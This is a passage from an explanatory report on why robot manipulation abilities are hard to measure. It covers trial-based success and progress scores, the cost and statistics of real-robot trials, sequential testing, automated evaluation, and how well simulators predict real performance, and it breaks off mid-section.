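# The under-measurement of robotic and physical-world AI capabilities

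## What it means to measure a robot's ability

Researchers usually measure a robot's ability by giving it a task, letting it try a number of times and counting the successes. Most of the tasks involve manipulation, which means handling objects (picking up a cup, opening a drawer, folding a shirt) as distinct from moving through a space. For decades, few people outside research needed a general test of this kind. *ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) cites an International Federation of Robotics count of more than 4.3 million industrial robots operating worldwide. These robots do well mainly in controlled factory settings, where a manager can judge a welding arm by its welds.

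A robot meant for any kitchen or warehouse is harder to judge than one built for a single setting, because its owner cares how it handles cups and counters that its builders never had in mind. Roboticists have written many benchmarks (standard tests with set tasks and scoring) for such robots. A recurring complaint is that few of these benchmarks stay in use, and that scores from different laboratories or years seldom allow a fair comparison. Whether the complaint is right depends on what goes into a single score, which is easiest to see by following one task from start to finish.

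### From camera image to score

Suppose a robot has to put a cup in a dishwasher, and it is the kind of robot on which *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested a model from the company Physical Intelligence. It has a wheeled base, a torso that moves up and down, two arms with pincer grippers, and four cameras. A robot's embodiment is its particular body, including the interface through which software commands it.

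A robot's policy is the program or trained model that turns what the robot senses into movements. It takes in camera pictures, joint positions and a person's instruction. The policy π0.5 first outputs a few words naming the next step, such as "pick up the cup". It then outputs target positions for the arms, grippers and torso and a target speed for the base, 18 or 19 numbers in all, 50 times a second. Simple feedback controllers drive the motors towards those targets, and no other software plans a path or checks for collisions. Its successor, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), predicts 50 steps at once, which is one second of motion on most of the robots in the paper. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps, then the model predicts again from new pictures.

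One such attempt, from a set starting position, is called a trial (or an episode or rollout). *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) defines the measurement formally. The policy, $\pi(a \mid o, l)$, is the probability of an action $a$ given an observation $o$ and an instruction $l$. The task is a function $T$ that assigns 1 to every state of the world that counts as success and 0 to every other. Starting positions come from a distribution $\rho$. For example, the cup may be a little further left, or its handle may be turned away. The tester wants to know the probability that a trial starting from $\rho$ ends with $T = 1$. Nobody can observe this probability directly, so the tester runs a number of trials and reports the success rate, which is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task. The same robot can have a very different success rate under a different $\rho$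 or $T$.

$T$ is harder to define than it looks. A simulator tracks the position of every object, so *BiGym* (2024), a simulated household benchmark, can use an exact rule for loading cups. The rule is that every cup must touch the middle tray and the gripper must have let go, so a cup lying on its side would pass. With a real dishwasher, a person generally has to look and judge whether the robot succeeded. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, pause with the empty cup, put it on the table and tip it over. Two of the three researchers present thought the trial was a failure, and the third thought it was a success.

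Success rates also leave out partial progress, so many laboratories add a progress score, which gives credit for each completed step of a task. When Black and colleagues had robots move four dishes into a sink, each dish earned one point for being picked up and one for reaching the sink, for a maximum of eight. A robot that lifts all four but drops the last one on the way gets seven. Ten such trials would give a progress score of 87.5% and a success rate of zero. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), on another robot model, defines both measures for its 31 real-robot tasks, with ten trials of each task.

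A robot's success rate on a whole task and its progress through the individual steps are both useful measures. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested one policy that finished a pancake-serving task in only 4 of 23 trials but flipped the pancake in all 23. Someone deciding what to fix next needs to know which steps worked, while someone relying on the robot needs to know how often it finishes the task. A reader who sees "80%" in an announcement should first find out which of the two it measures.

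### Three ways to control the robot

The oldest way to get a robot to put a cup in a dishwasher is to program the routine by hand. *Solving Service Robot Tasks* (2019) describes how the University of Texas team UT Austin Villa did this for the 2019 RoboCup@Home, a yearly contest for household robots. The robot drove to the dining table and asked people to hand it the dishes, because small and oddly shaped objects are hard to grasp. It then drove to the dishwasher's known location, found a corner of the machine with its distance sensors, lined itself up, and lowered the object into the rack. The team took great care over placement because one misplaced item meant disqualification. A routine like this can work well in the room it was planned for, but its success there gives almost no information about how the robot would do in any other room.

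Vision-language-action models, such as π0.5 and π0.7, replace the routine with training. Developers start from a model that has already learned from pictures and text on the web, then train it on recordings of robots at work. Many recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's arms from a distance while the system stores the camera images and the movements. In the basic recipe, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise the average of $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, l)$ over the recordings. This makes the operator's next movement, $a$, as probable as possible given the camera image, $o$, and the instruction, $l$.

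Developers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller body of data for one task or one robot. A policy fine-tuned on recordings of a particular dishwasher might load that dishwasher perfectly but fail with a different one. Researchers are therefore interested in transfer, which is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Black and colleagues observe that vision-language-action models are still typically tested in surroundings close to their training data. They tested their own model in mock rooms and three real homes that were not in its training data. Ai and colleagues tested transfer between robots. Their model folded a T-shirt with a pair of long, heavy arms, although it had no recordings of those arms handling laundry. It did about as well as expert teleoperators did on their own first attempts with that robot. A success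 rate alone does not show whether a policy succeeded in new conditions or repeated a task it was trained on, so the score means little without a description of the training data.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest arrangement, "LLM as policy", which uses no robot training. No learned policy sits between the language model and the robot, and nobody fine-tunes the language model for the robot or the task. The model receives three camera views and the state of the arms, and replies with a target position, orientation or grip for either hand. Ordinary software rejects impossible targets and works out the joint movements for the rest. The model gets at most 100 turns per trial by default, while π0.5 issues 100 targets in two seconds. This severely limits the model's ability to catch anything that moves, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still outranked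 40 trained policies on the simulated benchmark RoboDojo.

Researchers had used language models with robots before, mostly as planners. The model chose the next step, and a trained policy or a scripted skill carried it out. The success rate of such a hybrid measures both parts together, so improving either one can raise it.

### A robot test beside a text benchmark

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes MMLU, a test whose scores technology executives cite to shareholders, as a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. An engineer can run it on a new language model with a file and some computing time, but the process is different for a robot.

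| Step | Text benchmark | Robot test |
|---|---|---|
| Get the test | Copy the questions | Ship or build the robot, buy the objects, mount the cameras |
| Prepare an item | Load the next question | Put each object in its starting position |
| Run | Many questions at once, as fast as the computers allow | One trial per robot, in real time, usually with a person standing by |
| Score | A program compares the answer with a key | A person, or a classifier trained for the purpose, judges the result |
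| Prepare the next item | Nothing to do | Return the scene to a starting position; repair what broke |

Checking each new policy's predicted movements against the same large set of recorded robot trials can't replace running the policy, because the task is interactive. Chris Paxton, a robotics researcher, explains in *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* that small errors accumulate over a trial and that a good policy detects and recovers from them, which no fixed recording can show. Different movements can also work equally well. If the operator in the recording held the cup by the handle, a policy that grips it by the rim would score worse even if it loaded the dishwasher successfully.

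So the trials have to be run, and much of what they require is people's time. Zhou and colleagues report that a thorough comparison of OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, with its rivals took more than 2,500 trials on four robot set-ups and over 100 hours of human labour. That is roughly two and a half minutes of labour per trial, not counting any trials run during development. Totals for whole benchmarks are hard to find. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction*, surveyed how people build such tests and decided against comparing the resources used in figures, because most benchmark papers give no comparable account of money, working hours or robot time.

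Nearly everything listed in the table can vary between tests. Laboratories have to reproduce the layout and the lighting, and *RoboArena* (2025), a project for testing policies at several institutions, adds manufacturing differences between robots to the list. Even a single laboratory can fail to reproduce its own results. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from one group of starting positions. After the lab was reorganised, they ran it eight more times from the same positions, and it failed every time. They noticed the change only because they had recorded where each trial began.

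A separate difficulty is luck. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, split it into two parts. Suppose a tester builds $K$ random scenes and makes $J$ attempts at every task in each. The variance of the average success rate is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2 + B/J}{K}$$

where $\sigma^2$ reflects how much the robot's true success rate differs from scene to scene, and $B$ reflects chance differences between attempts in the same scene. More attempts per scene shrink only the second term. With ten scenes, a thousand attempts in each would still leave the tester unsure whether those ten were typical. Text benchmarks have a version of this problem too, but there the cure is more questions, which cost little to run. For a robot the cure is more scenes, and somebody has to build them.

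This comparison makes language models look slightly easier to test than they are. Harder tests, such as those that require a model to write working software, need a functioning environment for every problem. But a program can restore that environment from a copy in moments, which no one can yet do with a real kitchen.

### Many benchmarks, few that last

In another essay, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, Paxton complains that robotics has "many benchmarks, but few evolving leaderboards." An evolving leaderboard is a public ranking that someone keeps updating as new policies appear. He gives PolaRiS as a typical example of a benchmark without one. He admires PolaRiS because its scores track real-world performance well, but it tested only the policies chosen when the paper was written. He adds that with so many benchmarks, developers can pick the ones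 on which their own model does best.

At Meta, Paxton helped run HomeRobot, a contest in which a robot had to fetch any named object in a home and carry it to a named place. Roughly 60 teams entered the simulated round, and the organisers briefly tested three entries in a real apartment. Much of the work went into dealing with simulator bugs, and the robot cost $25,000, too much for most people to practise on at home. Paxton says that such a ranking is expensive to run and also depends on researchers' enthusiasm, which fades if the tasks are too easy or too hard. Lai and colleagues add that the work continues after launch, with licences, version control and fresh hidden tests to manage. They say automation tends to shift the work of a benchmark to checking and upkeep.

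Robotics has shared benchmarks, so the complaint is too strong if taken literally, but the field lacks a long, shared record of physical trials. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, counted 79 papers in March 2026 alone that reported results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with written instructions. But a high LIBERO score may show little about a robot's ability, since a small network that cannot read the instructions came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of the benchmark's four parts. Paxton himself lists three recently updated leaderboards, but two of them use only simulation. *Embodied Arena* (2025) gathers 22 benchmarks on one platform to get round their incompatible formats and measures. These benchmarks cover answering questions about a scene, navigation and planning, but not the control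 of a gripper.

Robotics has had chances to start a continuous series of comparable scores. RoboCup has run since 1997 and still requires teams to bring their robots to one site. The first Amazon Picking Challenge, held over two days in Seattle in 2015, asked robots to take goods from warehouse shelves, and *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) surveyed the 26 teams that took part. *The ACRV Picking Benchmark* (2016) identified a lack of reproducibility as the contest's major drawback and offered a shelf-picking test that laboratories could set up themselves. The DARPA Robotics Challenge, run by the US defence research agency, had robots drive vehicles, turn valves and use tools in a simulated disaster, but it also came to an end. *Benchmarking in Manipulation Research* (2015) introduced the YCB set, which gave laboratories the same household items and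 instructions for using them. Gläßer and colleagues still use 79 of these objects in 2026, but no continuous series of comparable scores developed around the set.

Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to a conflict between three goals. A good benchmark should be realistic, open to anyone, and authentic, by which they mean that everyone can be shown to do the same task under the same rules. Contests are realistic and authentic, but only people who can travel can take part, and the conditions are hard to recreate afterwards. Object sets are realistic and open, but readers have to trust each laboratory's account of its own trials. Simulation is open and easy to verify, but less realistic. Their solution is to mail standard kits to laboratories and judge the submitted results centrally. This method is too new to have a track record.

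Even a perfect test of policies would leave out the robot's hardware. Paxton points out that joints, motors, sensors and heat often affect the outcome more than the algorithm does, so an honest comparison of the humanoid robots now available would look like a sporting event in a test kitchen, with a prize for loading a dishwasher fastest. He does not expect the big companies to enter soon, because they have too much to lose.

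## Testing on real robots: cost, scoring and the number of trials

Researchers who compare robot policies usually run only 10 to 60 real trials in each setting. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, say the number is low because resetting the scene takes work and large models are slow. That is enough trials to distinguish a good policy from a hopeless one, but seldom from a slightly better one. Running more trials reduces the effect of luck, but doesn't correct a procedure that favours one of the policies. Such bias can enter at almost any step, from laying out the objects to recording the score.

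### From the starting layout to the reset

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the Toyota Research Institute's testing procedure. To set the starting layout, operators watched a screen that laid the live camera picture over a picture of the desired scene, and moved the objects until the two matched. They still misplaced objects, left some out, or mistakenly used similar-looking ones. Food, liquids and soft objects were especially hard to arrange. A sliced apple cannot go back to its starting state, so the next trial begins with a slightly different apple.

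Many laboratories control their trials less carefully. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) compares seven policies on 12 tabletop tasks, using small, largely 3D-printable arms. Its operators placed the objects at random within a range set for each task but did not record the positions, so nobody can check whether one policy got easier layouts than another by chance.

Lighting and camera position matter because a policy may depend on details of the picture that a person would ignore. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which changes in lighting and camera position cut success rates by 30 to 50%. In the ArmnetBench trials, six of the seven policies were tested with one robot's front camera out of alignment and another's wrist camera slightly blurred. The exception, MolmoAct 2, still came second to last, so the faults probably did not change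 the winner, but they could have lowered the other six scores.

The order of the trials can also favour a policy. If a laboratory tests one policy on Monday and its rival on Tuesday, a change in the room can look like a difference between the policies. Objects also wear out, as a carton and a strip of velcro did during the ArmnetBench trials. The Toyota team dealt with this by testing in bundles. The operator set up one layout, ran every policy from it once in random order, and then moved to the next layout. The operator did not know which policy was running.

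This blinding matters most at the end of a trial, when someone has to decide whether to give up. Toyota's operators stopped a real trial when the robot succeeded, behaved dangerously, or made no progress for a while, whereas their simulator cut each trial off after a fixed time. When the team applied the simulator's limit to recordings of the real trials, one model's success rate at turning a mug the right way up fell from 88% to 50%. An operator who hopes the new policy will win could easily give it another twenty seconds without intending to cheat.

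Judging success was a smaller source of error, at least with trained staff and written criteria. A separate group at Toyota rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials. The group disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of the trials it rechecked, or about one trial in a set of 50. It disagreed on 6.25% of the more detailed questions about individual steps.

After each trial, the operator resets the scene. ArmnetBench discarded two of its 2,520 trials because of faulty resets. Breakages are harder to judge, because a motor may fail through bad luck or because the policy drove the arm into the table. If a laboratory discards every trial with a hardware fault, a clumsy policy will look better than it is, so the laboratory needs to decide before testing starts which faults justify discarding a trial.

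Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. Developers naturally want to present the best one, but choosing it by its score can also bias the reported result upward. Suppose five checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50%, and the developer gives each ten trials and reports the highest score. On average, that score will be 68%. Developers can avoid this bias by choosing a checkpoint on one set of trials and reporting its results on a fresh set, but this requires more trials.

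### What a trial costs

Published times per trial vary with the task and what is counted. *RoboDojo* (2026), which includes ten real trials per task, reports 180 trials in 202 minutes, or about 67 seconds each, including the reset. The OpenVLA comparison took more than twice as much labour per trial. Toyota's longest task, coring and slicing an apple and then cleaning the knife, can last three minutes, excluding the time to set up the next layout.

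*R2S-Eval* (2026) finds that the total time an operator spends placing objects, running the robot, monitoring it and recording the result grows about in proportion to the number of trials. The follow-up to the Toyota study, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026), thanks three people for evaluation and data collection and another five for checking the quality of the evaluations.

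Cheap hardware reduces part of the cost of testing. The ArmnetBench team spent roughly $359 on each one-armed station and $477 on each two-armed one, excluding the computer that ran the policies. Spread over the whole benchmark, the three stations cost about 47 cents per trial. One operator supervised all three and, the team later estimated, did about ten seconds of active work per trial. The operator also had to watch the robots between resets, so the full labour cost was higher than those ten seconds suggest.

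*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends dividing all the resources a test consumes, including those used in failed attempts, by the number of successes. The total should also include human help with resets, takeovers and maintenance. If each trial takes 67 seconds and half succeed, the test takes 134 seconds per success, before counting repairs.

These costs affect what researchers check. After finishing its trials, the Toyota team found a programming error that had put some of the training data on the wrong scale. Repeating the real trials with a corrected model was too expensive, so the team measured the error's effect only in simulation. *XPolicyLab* (2026), which describes shared software for testing policies, concludes that the cost of physical trials now limits progress more than the cost of simulated ones.

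### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot loads a cup successfully in five of ten trials. The best single estimate of its true success rate is 50%, but a much better or worse robot could easily have produced the same result. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. For $k$ successes in $n$ trials, the exact lower limit $p_L$ and upper limit $p_U$ solve

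$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025.$$

The first equation gives the lower limit, which is the true success rate at which five or more successes in ten trials would occur 2.5% of the time. The second gives the upper limit, the rate at which five or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. The resulting interval runs from about 19% to 81%. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of 69%.

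Larger samples narrow the interval slowly. Snyder and colleagues estimate the margin of error for $n$ trials at about $1/\sqrt{n}$ on either side, if the success rate is between 25% and 75% and there are at least 36 trials. The margin is therefore about 14 percentage points for 50 trials and 10 points for 100. Halving it takes four times as many trials.

Comparing two policies takes more trials still, because both scores are uncertain. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true success rates and $\bar p$ their average. The number of trials needed for each policy is approximately

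$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table applies the formula to a single task and converts the result into total working time for both policies, first at RoboDojo's pace and then at that of the OpenVLA comparison.

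| True success rates | Trials of each policy | Time at 67 seconds per trial | Time at 2.4 minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 39 | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| 50% and 70% | 93 | 3.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 50% and 60% | 388 | 14.5 hours | 31 hours |
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 | 58.5 hours | 125 hours |

Confirming a ten-point gain in success rate, a respectable improvement for a new policy, takes about 390 trials of each policy. With the more usual 50 trials each, a test has an 80% chance of distinguishing a policy that succeeds 50% of the time from a better one only if the better one succeeds at least about 77% of the time.

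High reliability calls for a different calculation. A robot with a true success rate of 99% will rarely fail in 50 trials, but neither will one at 98%. If a robot succeeds in every one of $n$ trials, the tester can claim a success rate of at least $r$ with 95% confidence once

$$r^{\,n}\le 0.05, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln r}.$$

For $r=0.99$ this requires 299 trials without a failure. If the robot fails once, the requirement rises to 473 trials, and 99.9% reliability requires 2,995 trials even with no failures. These standards are reasonable for a household robot, since one that places each dish correctly 99% of the time would still make a mistake in about a quarter of 30-dish loads.

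All these formulas assume that the trials are independent and that the starting layouts represent the conditions of interest.

### The Toyota study of large behavior models

Barreiros and colleagues tested whether training a policy on many tasks makes it better at each one. They trained such policies, which they call "large behavior models", on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including demonstrations of more than 500 tasks that Toyota recorded itself. They compared these models, with and without fine-tuning on the task being tested, with policies trained from scratch on that task alone.

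The comparison took 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Three of the real tasks were short and had appeared in the training data, such as putting a kiwi in the centre of a table. Five were long and new to the models: clearing a kitchen counter, setting a breakfast table, fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel, slicing an apple and cleaning a litter box. Each policy got 50 real trials, or 200 simulated ones, per task and condition. Some conditions changed the objects, the lighting or the robot station. The researchers aimed for tasks with success rates near 50%, because differences between policies are clearest there. They warned readers to focus more on the comparisons than on the absolute scores.

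The team compared success rates using a sequential test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With three policies there are three pairs to compare, so the team divided the permitted 5% error rate among them (a Bonferroni correction). It did not correct for the number of tasks, so up to one task in twenty could show a false difference even if all the policies were equally good.

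With results pooled across tasks, the fine-tuned models beat the single-task policies both in simulation and on real robots. Results for individual tasks were less decisive. On familiar tasks under ordinary conditions, the fine-tuned model was clearly better in two of three real tasks but only three of 16 simulated ones. Under changed conditions, it was clearly better in 10 of the 16 simulated tasks, which suggests that broad training helps most when the surroundings differ from the demonstrations. On the breakfast table task, a model fine-tuned on only 15% of the recordings also did better than a single-task policy trained on all of them.

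Without fine-tuning, the general models did no better than the single-task policies overall, and they did worse on real robots under ordinary conditions. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model's robot stayed in its starting position throughout 89 of 200 trials.

The authors conclude that "there is significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". The arithmetic supports this for any paper that claims a ten-point gain from 50 trials. They acknowledge a related gap in their own study. Training also involves chance, so a second training run on the same data might produce a better or worse policy. Their confidence intervals account for chance in the trials but not in training. Measuring both would mean training each policy several times and testing every copy.

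### Stopping early

A fixed number of trials is wasteful when one policy is far ahead. But checking the results as they come in and stopping once the difference looks significant raises the false positive rate of an ordinary statistical test, because each check is another chance for a random difference to look significant. Ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the false positive rate to roughly 19%.

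A sequential test lets testers check results repeatedly without inflating the error rate. In STEP, the version that Snyder and colleagues developed for robots, the tester first sets a maximum number of trials and a permitted error rate, say 5%. Before testing begins, a computer works through every possible tally of successes for the two policies and calculates which are lopsided enough to justify stopping. It spreads the 5% evenly over the planned trials, so the total chance of a false alarm never exceeds 5%. After each pair of trials, the tester looks up the tally and either stops or continues.

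The number of trials saved depends on the gap between the two policies' success rates. In a towel-folding test, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 real trials and the other in 92%. STEP would have identified the better policy after 19 trials of each. With the maximum set at 500, it would have needed only 23, so allowing for a long test adds few trials when the gap is large. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than competing sequential tests.

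When two policies have similar success rates, any test needs many trials to tell them apart. OpenVLA put a carrot on a plate in 76 of 100 trials, and Octo, another openly available policy, did so in 68. None of the sequential tests could show which was better. The authors calculate that if those were the true rates, the tester would need to plan for about 500 trials of each policy, which is also what the formula above gives.

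Early stopping identifies the better policy but leaves both success rates uncertain. A policy that has succeeded in 10 of 19 trials could have a true rate anywhere from 29% to 76%. Tests that stop early also tend to stop on a lucky streak, so the measured gap between the policies is on average larger than the real one. The guarantee holds only if conditions stay the same throughout the test, so changes in lighting and worn objects are a problem here too.

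Evaluators can also learn about more conditions from the same number of trials by choosing the most informative ones. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes methods that pick the next camera position, table height or object position, within a limit of 100 real trials, to predict how the policy would perform in the remaining combinations. These predictions depend on a model of how performance varies between the tested combinations.

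### Robots that test themselves

AutoEval, built by Zhou and colleagues, is designed to reduce labour costs. After each trial, a vision-language model uses a camera image to answer a question such as "is the drawer open?". A second policy, trained on 50 to 100 demonstrations of tidying up, then returns the objects to a starting position. The system checks that the reset worked and messages a person if repeated attempts fail. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work.

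Over 24 hours, one station ran about 850 trials of opening and closing a drawer and needed human help three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that this took three minutes of human work, compared with about 16 hours to run the same trials by hand. A day of testing at this rate would be enough to distinguish a policy with a 50% success rate from one with a 60% success rate. Across six policies and five tasks, the scores had an average correlation of 0.942 with those from human-run tests.

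AutoEval and the human-run tests did not always agree. AutoEval recorded 12 successes in 50 trials for one cloth-folding policy, but the human-run test recorded only 3 in 50. Close inspection of 50 trials with a toy eggplant showed that the system had wrongly recorded three successes after failed resets. Errors like these do not average out with more trials, so a laboratory that runs 850 a day can get a very precise but wrong success rate. A person needs to recheck a sample of the results, as Toyota's staff did.

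When the system ran day and night, the inexpensive arm's motors overheated after about eight hours and success rates began to drift, so the team now pauses testing for 20 minutes every six hours. The system also repeats any trial in which a motor fails and leaves the failed trial out of the report. This keeps bad hardware from lowering a good policy's score. But many of those failures happened because the arm hit the scene too hard, so the rule also gives a policy that moves the arm too roughly a second attempt, which it would not get in a real home.

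The larger limitation is that the robot must be able to undo each task before the next trial, which it can do after opening a drawer but not after cutting an apple. AutoEval also keeps the lighting constant and does not yet vary the camera angle or the surroundings. If laboratories rely on automatic testing, they will have excellent figures for tasks that are easy to undo but far fewer for cooking, cleaning and repairs.

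### Whether partial credit makes small samples enough

One objection to focusing on the number of trials is that progress scores give more information per trial than pass-or-fail scores, so 20 trials scored for progress might be as informative as 100 scored pass-or-fail.

There is good evidence for part of this claim. In the Toyota study, success rates separated the fine-tuned model from the single-task policy on two of the five long real tasks, while progress scores from the same trials separated them on four. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a sequential test called N-SCORE for scores of this kind. It keeps a running total of evidence, $X$, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

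$$X_n = X_{n-1}\left[1+\xi_n\,(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\right].$$

Here $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the new and old policies' progress scores, between 0 and 1. The weight $\xi_n$, also between 0 and 1, depends only on earlier trials. With a weight of 0.5, a trial in which the new policy scores 0.9 and the old one 0.4 multiplies the total by 1.25. If the new policy is no better, the total does not tend to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore stop at 20 and conclude that the new policy is better, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

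On data from more than 4,500 real and 2,000 simulated trials, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests that fix the number in advance, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that measure only success.

A robot's score depends on how the rubric's designer divides the task into steps. Toyota's rubric for the apple task has 14 yes-or-no questions, and six of them concern wiping the knife and putting it away. A robot that cores and slices the apple perfectly but leaves the dirty knife on the table would score 8 out of 14. A robot that picks up the apple, the corer and the knife, cuts nothing, and then completes all six cleanup steps would score 9. If the rubric counted cleanup as a single step, the first robot would score 8 out of 9 and the second would score 4. Running more trials would only make the tester more confident in whichever ranking the rubric produced.

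Rubrics can also penalise unexpected solutions. The Toyota team notes that the steps in its simulated tasks reflect the task designer's strategy, so a policy that finds a different route may lose credit. Finer human judgements do not always add much information. ArmnetBench operators could mark a trial as "suboptimal" when the robot reached the goal clumsily, but used the label in only 3.5% of trials.

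Developers comparing two versions of a policy can therefore justify running fewer trials if they give partial credit under a rubric fixed in advance. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend reporting partial-credit scores alongside the success rate, test conditions, a statistical analysis and a description of how the robot failed. Yang and colleagues suggest categories of failure, such as missing the object, dropping it or choosing the wrong action. Partial credit does not reduce the 299 trials needed to show 99% reliability, because a nearly loaded dishwasher still counts as a failure in those trials.

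## Simulation as a substitute for real trials

In simulation, resetting a scene takes a moment, nothing wears out, and a laboratory can run many trials at once. This let the Toyota team run many more simulated trials than real ones. Simulated scores are good evidence about real robots only if they agree with real scores, and researchers need real trials to check that. Scores from several recent simulators agree well with real ones, at least for the kinds of policy the researchers tried.

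### How a simulated trial works

Suppose the task is again to put a cup in a dishwasher. The simulator stores the position and speed of every object and robot joint. Each object has a detailed, coloured surface for the camera images and a simpler shape for collisions, because checking the exact surface for contact would take too long. The simpler shape is often made of boxes or other solid blocks. Each object needs a mass and a friction coefficient, which are often rough estimates. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, took the densities of most of their objects from GPT-4 or a Google search.

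The trial then runs as a loop. A renderer draws what each camera would see, and the policy responds with a movement, just as it would on a real robot. A simulated controller turns the movement into forces at the joints. A physics engine then works out which surfaces touch and how they push on each other, and moves the scene forward by a small time step. In SIMPLER, the set of simulated tests that Li and colleagues built, a step lasts two milliseconds. After a number of steps, the renderer draws new pictures and the loop repeats. On one consumer graphics card, a single SIMPLER scene runs about seven times faster than a real trial.

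The success check reads the stored positions directly. The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, describes a detailed version of this check. Each task in the X2Real benchmark is a set of steps, each with a physical condition, and a step counts only after the steps it depends on are complete. A robot therefore gets no credit for a drawer that was already closed when the trial began.

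### Where the sim-to-real gap comes from

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on a real robot. Yang and colleagues cite performance drops of up to 24 to 30% when policies trained in simulation are moved to real robots. A policy trained on real robots often scores lower in simulation, because the simulator differs from the conditions it was trained in.

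Contact is the hardest part of a simulation to get right. Whether a cup slips depends on the friction between the gripper's pads and the glaze, and on exactly where they touch. X Square Robot tested a policy trained only on real data and found that it put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones. These success rates understate the difference, because the real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one needed about ten. The gap in success rates was much larger when the task was to place a pair of glasses on a shelf, which the policy did in 70% of real trials and never in simulation. In simulation, a clumsy first attempt could fold the legs of the glasses and leave them in a position that the policy had not learned to handle.

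Soft objects and liquids are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid cup, but a towel can fold in countless ways, and each fold presses on the others. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that its simulated benchmark concentrates on rigid objects on a table and does not properly cover cloth, cables or bags. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a robot can do laundry or cook.

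A simulated arm may also respond differently to the same commands. When Li and colleagues replayed recorded commands with the real controller's settings, the simulated arm missed a can that the real one had picked up. The simulated arm succeeded after they tuned its joints to follow the recorded path. Simulators often leave out the noise and blur of real cameras and the delays in real images and commands. Many also pause the simulation while the policy computes its next movement.

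The simulated robot's appearance can also affect the result. The Octo-Base policy never succeeded at one set of SIMPLER tasks when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of trials after the researchers recoloured the arm to match photographs. They then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and confirmed that Octo-Base was more sensitive to the arm's appearance than another policy. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, separated appearance from physics by having a real robot move while its policy saw simulated images. In these tasks, which involved only rigid objects, the images were the main source of error.

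Navigation is easier to simulate than manipulation. A robot driving through a flat tries not to touch anything, and the walls stay where they are, so a 3D scan of the rooms supplies most of what the simulator needs. If the robot's path is two centimetres off, it still reaches the kitchen, but a gripper two centimetres off misses a cup's handle. It may also knock the cup over, so that the next simulated attempt starts from a scene the real robot never faced. However, Li and colleagues cite work in which navigation policies trained in simulation exploited the simulator's flaws.

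### Measuring how well a simulator predicts

A simulator can be useful even if its success rates are wrong, as long as better policies get better scores. Researchers usually check this with two measures. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$, $S_i$ its simulated success rate, and $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ the averages over $N$ policies. The Pearson correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_{i}(R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i}(R_i-\bar R)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i}(S_i-\bar S)^2}}.$$

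The Pearson correlation between real and simulated scores is 1 if the policies fall on a rising straight line when one score is plotted against the other, and near 0 if the scores have no linear relationship. It is still 1 if the simulator halves every success rate.

Li and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this measure. It penalises a simulator that ranks every policy correctly but not along a straight line, and it can change a lot through luck when the policies are about equally good. They therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation:

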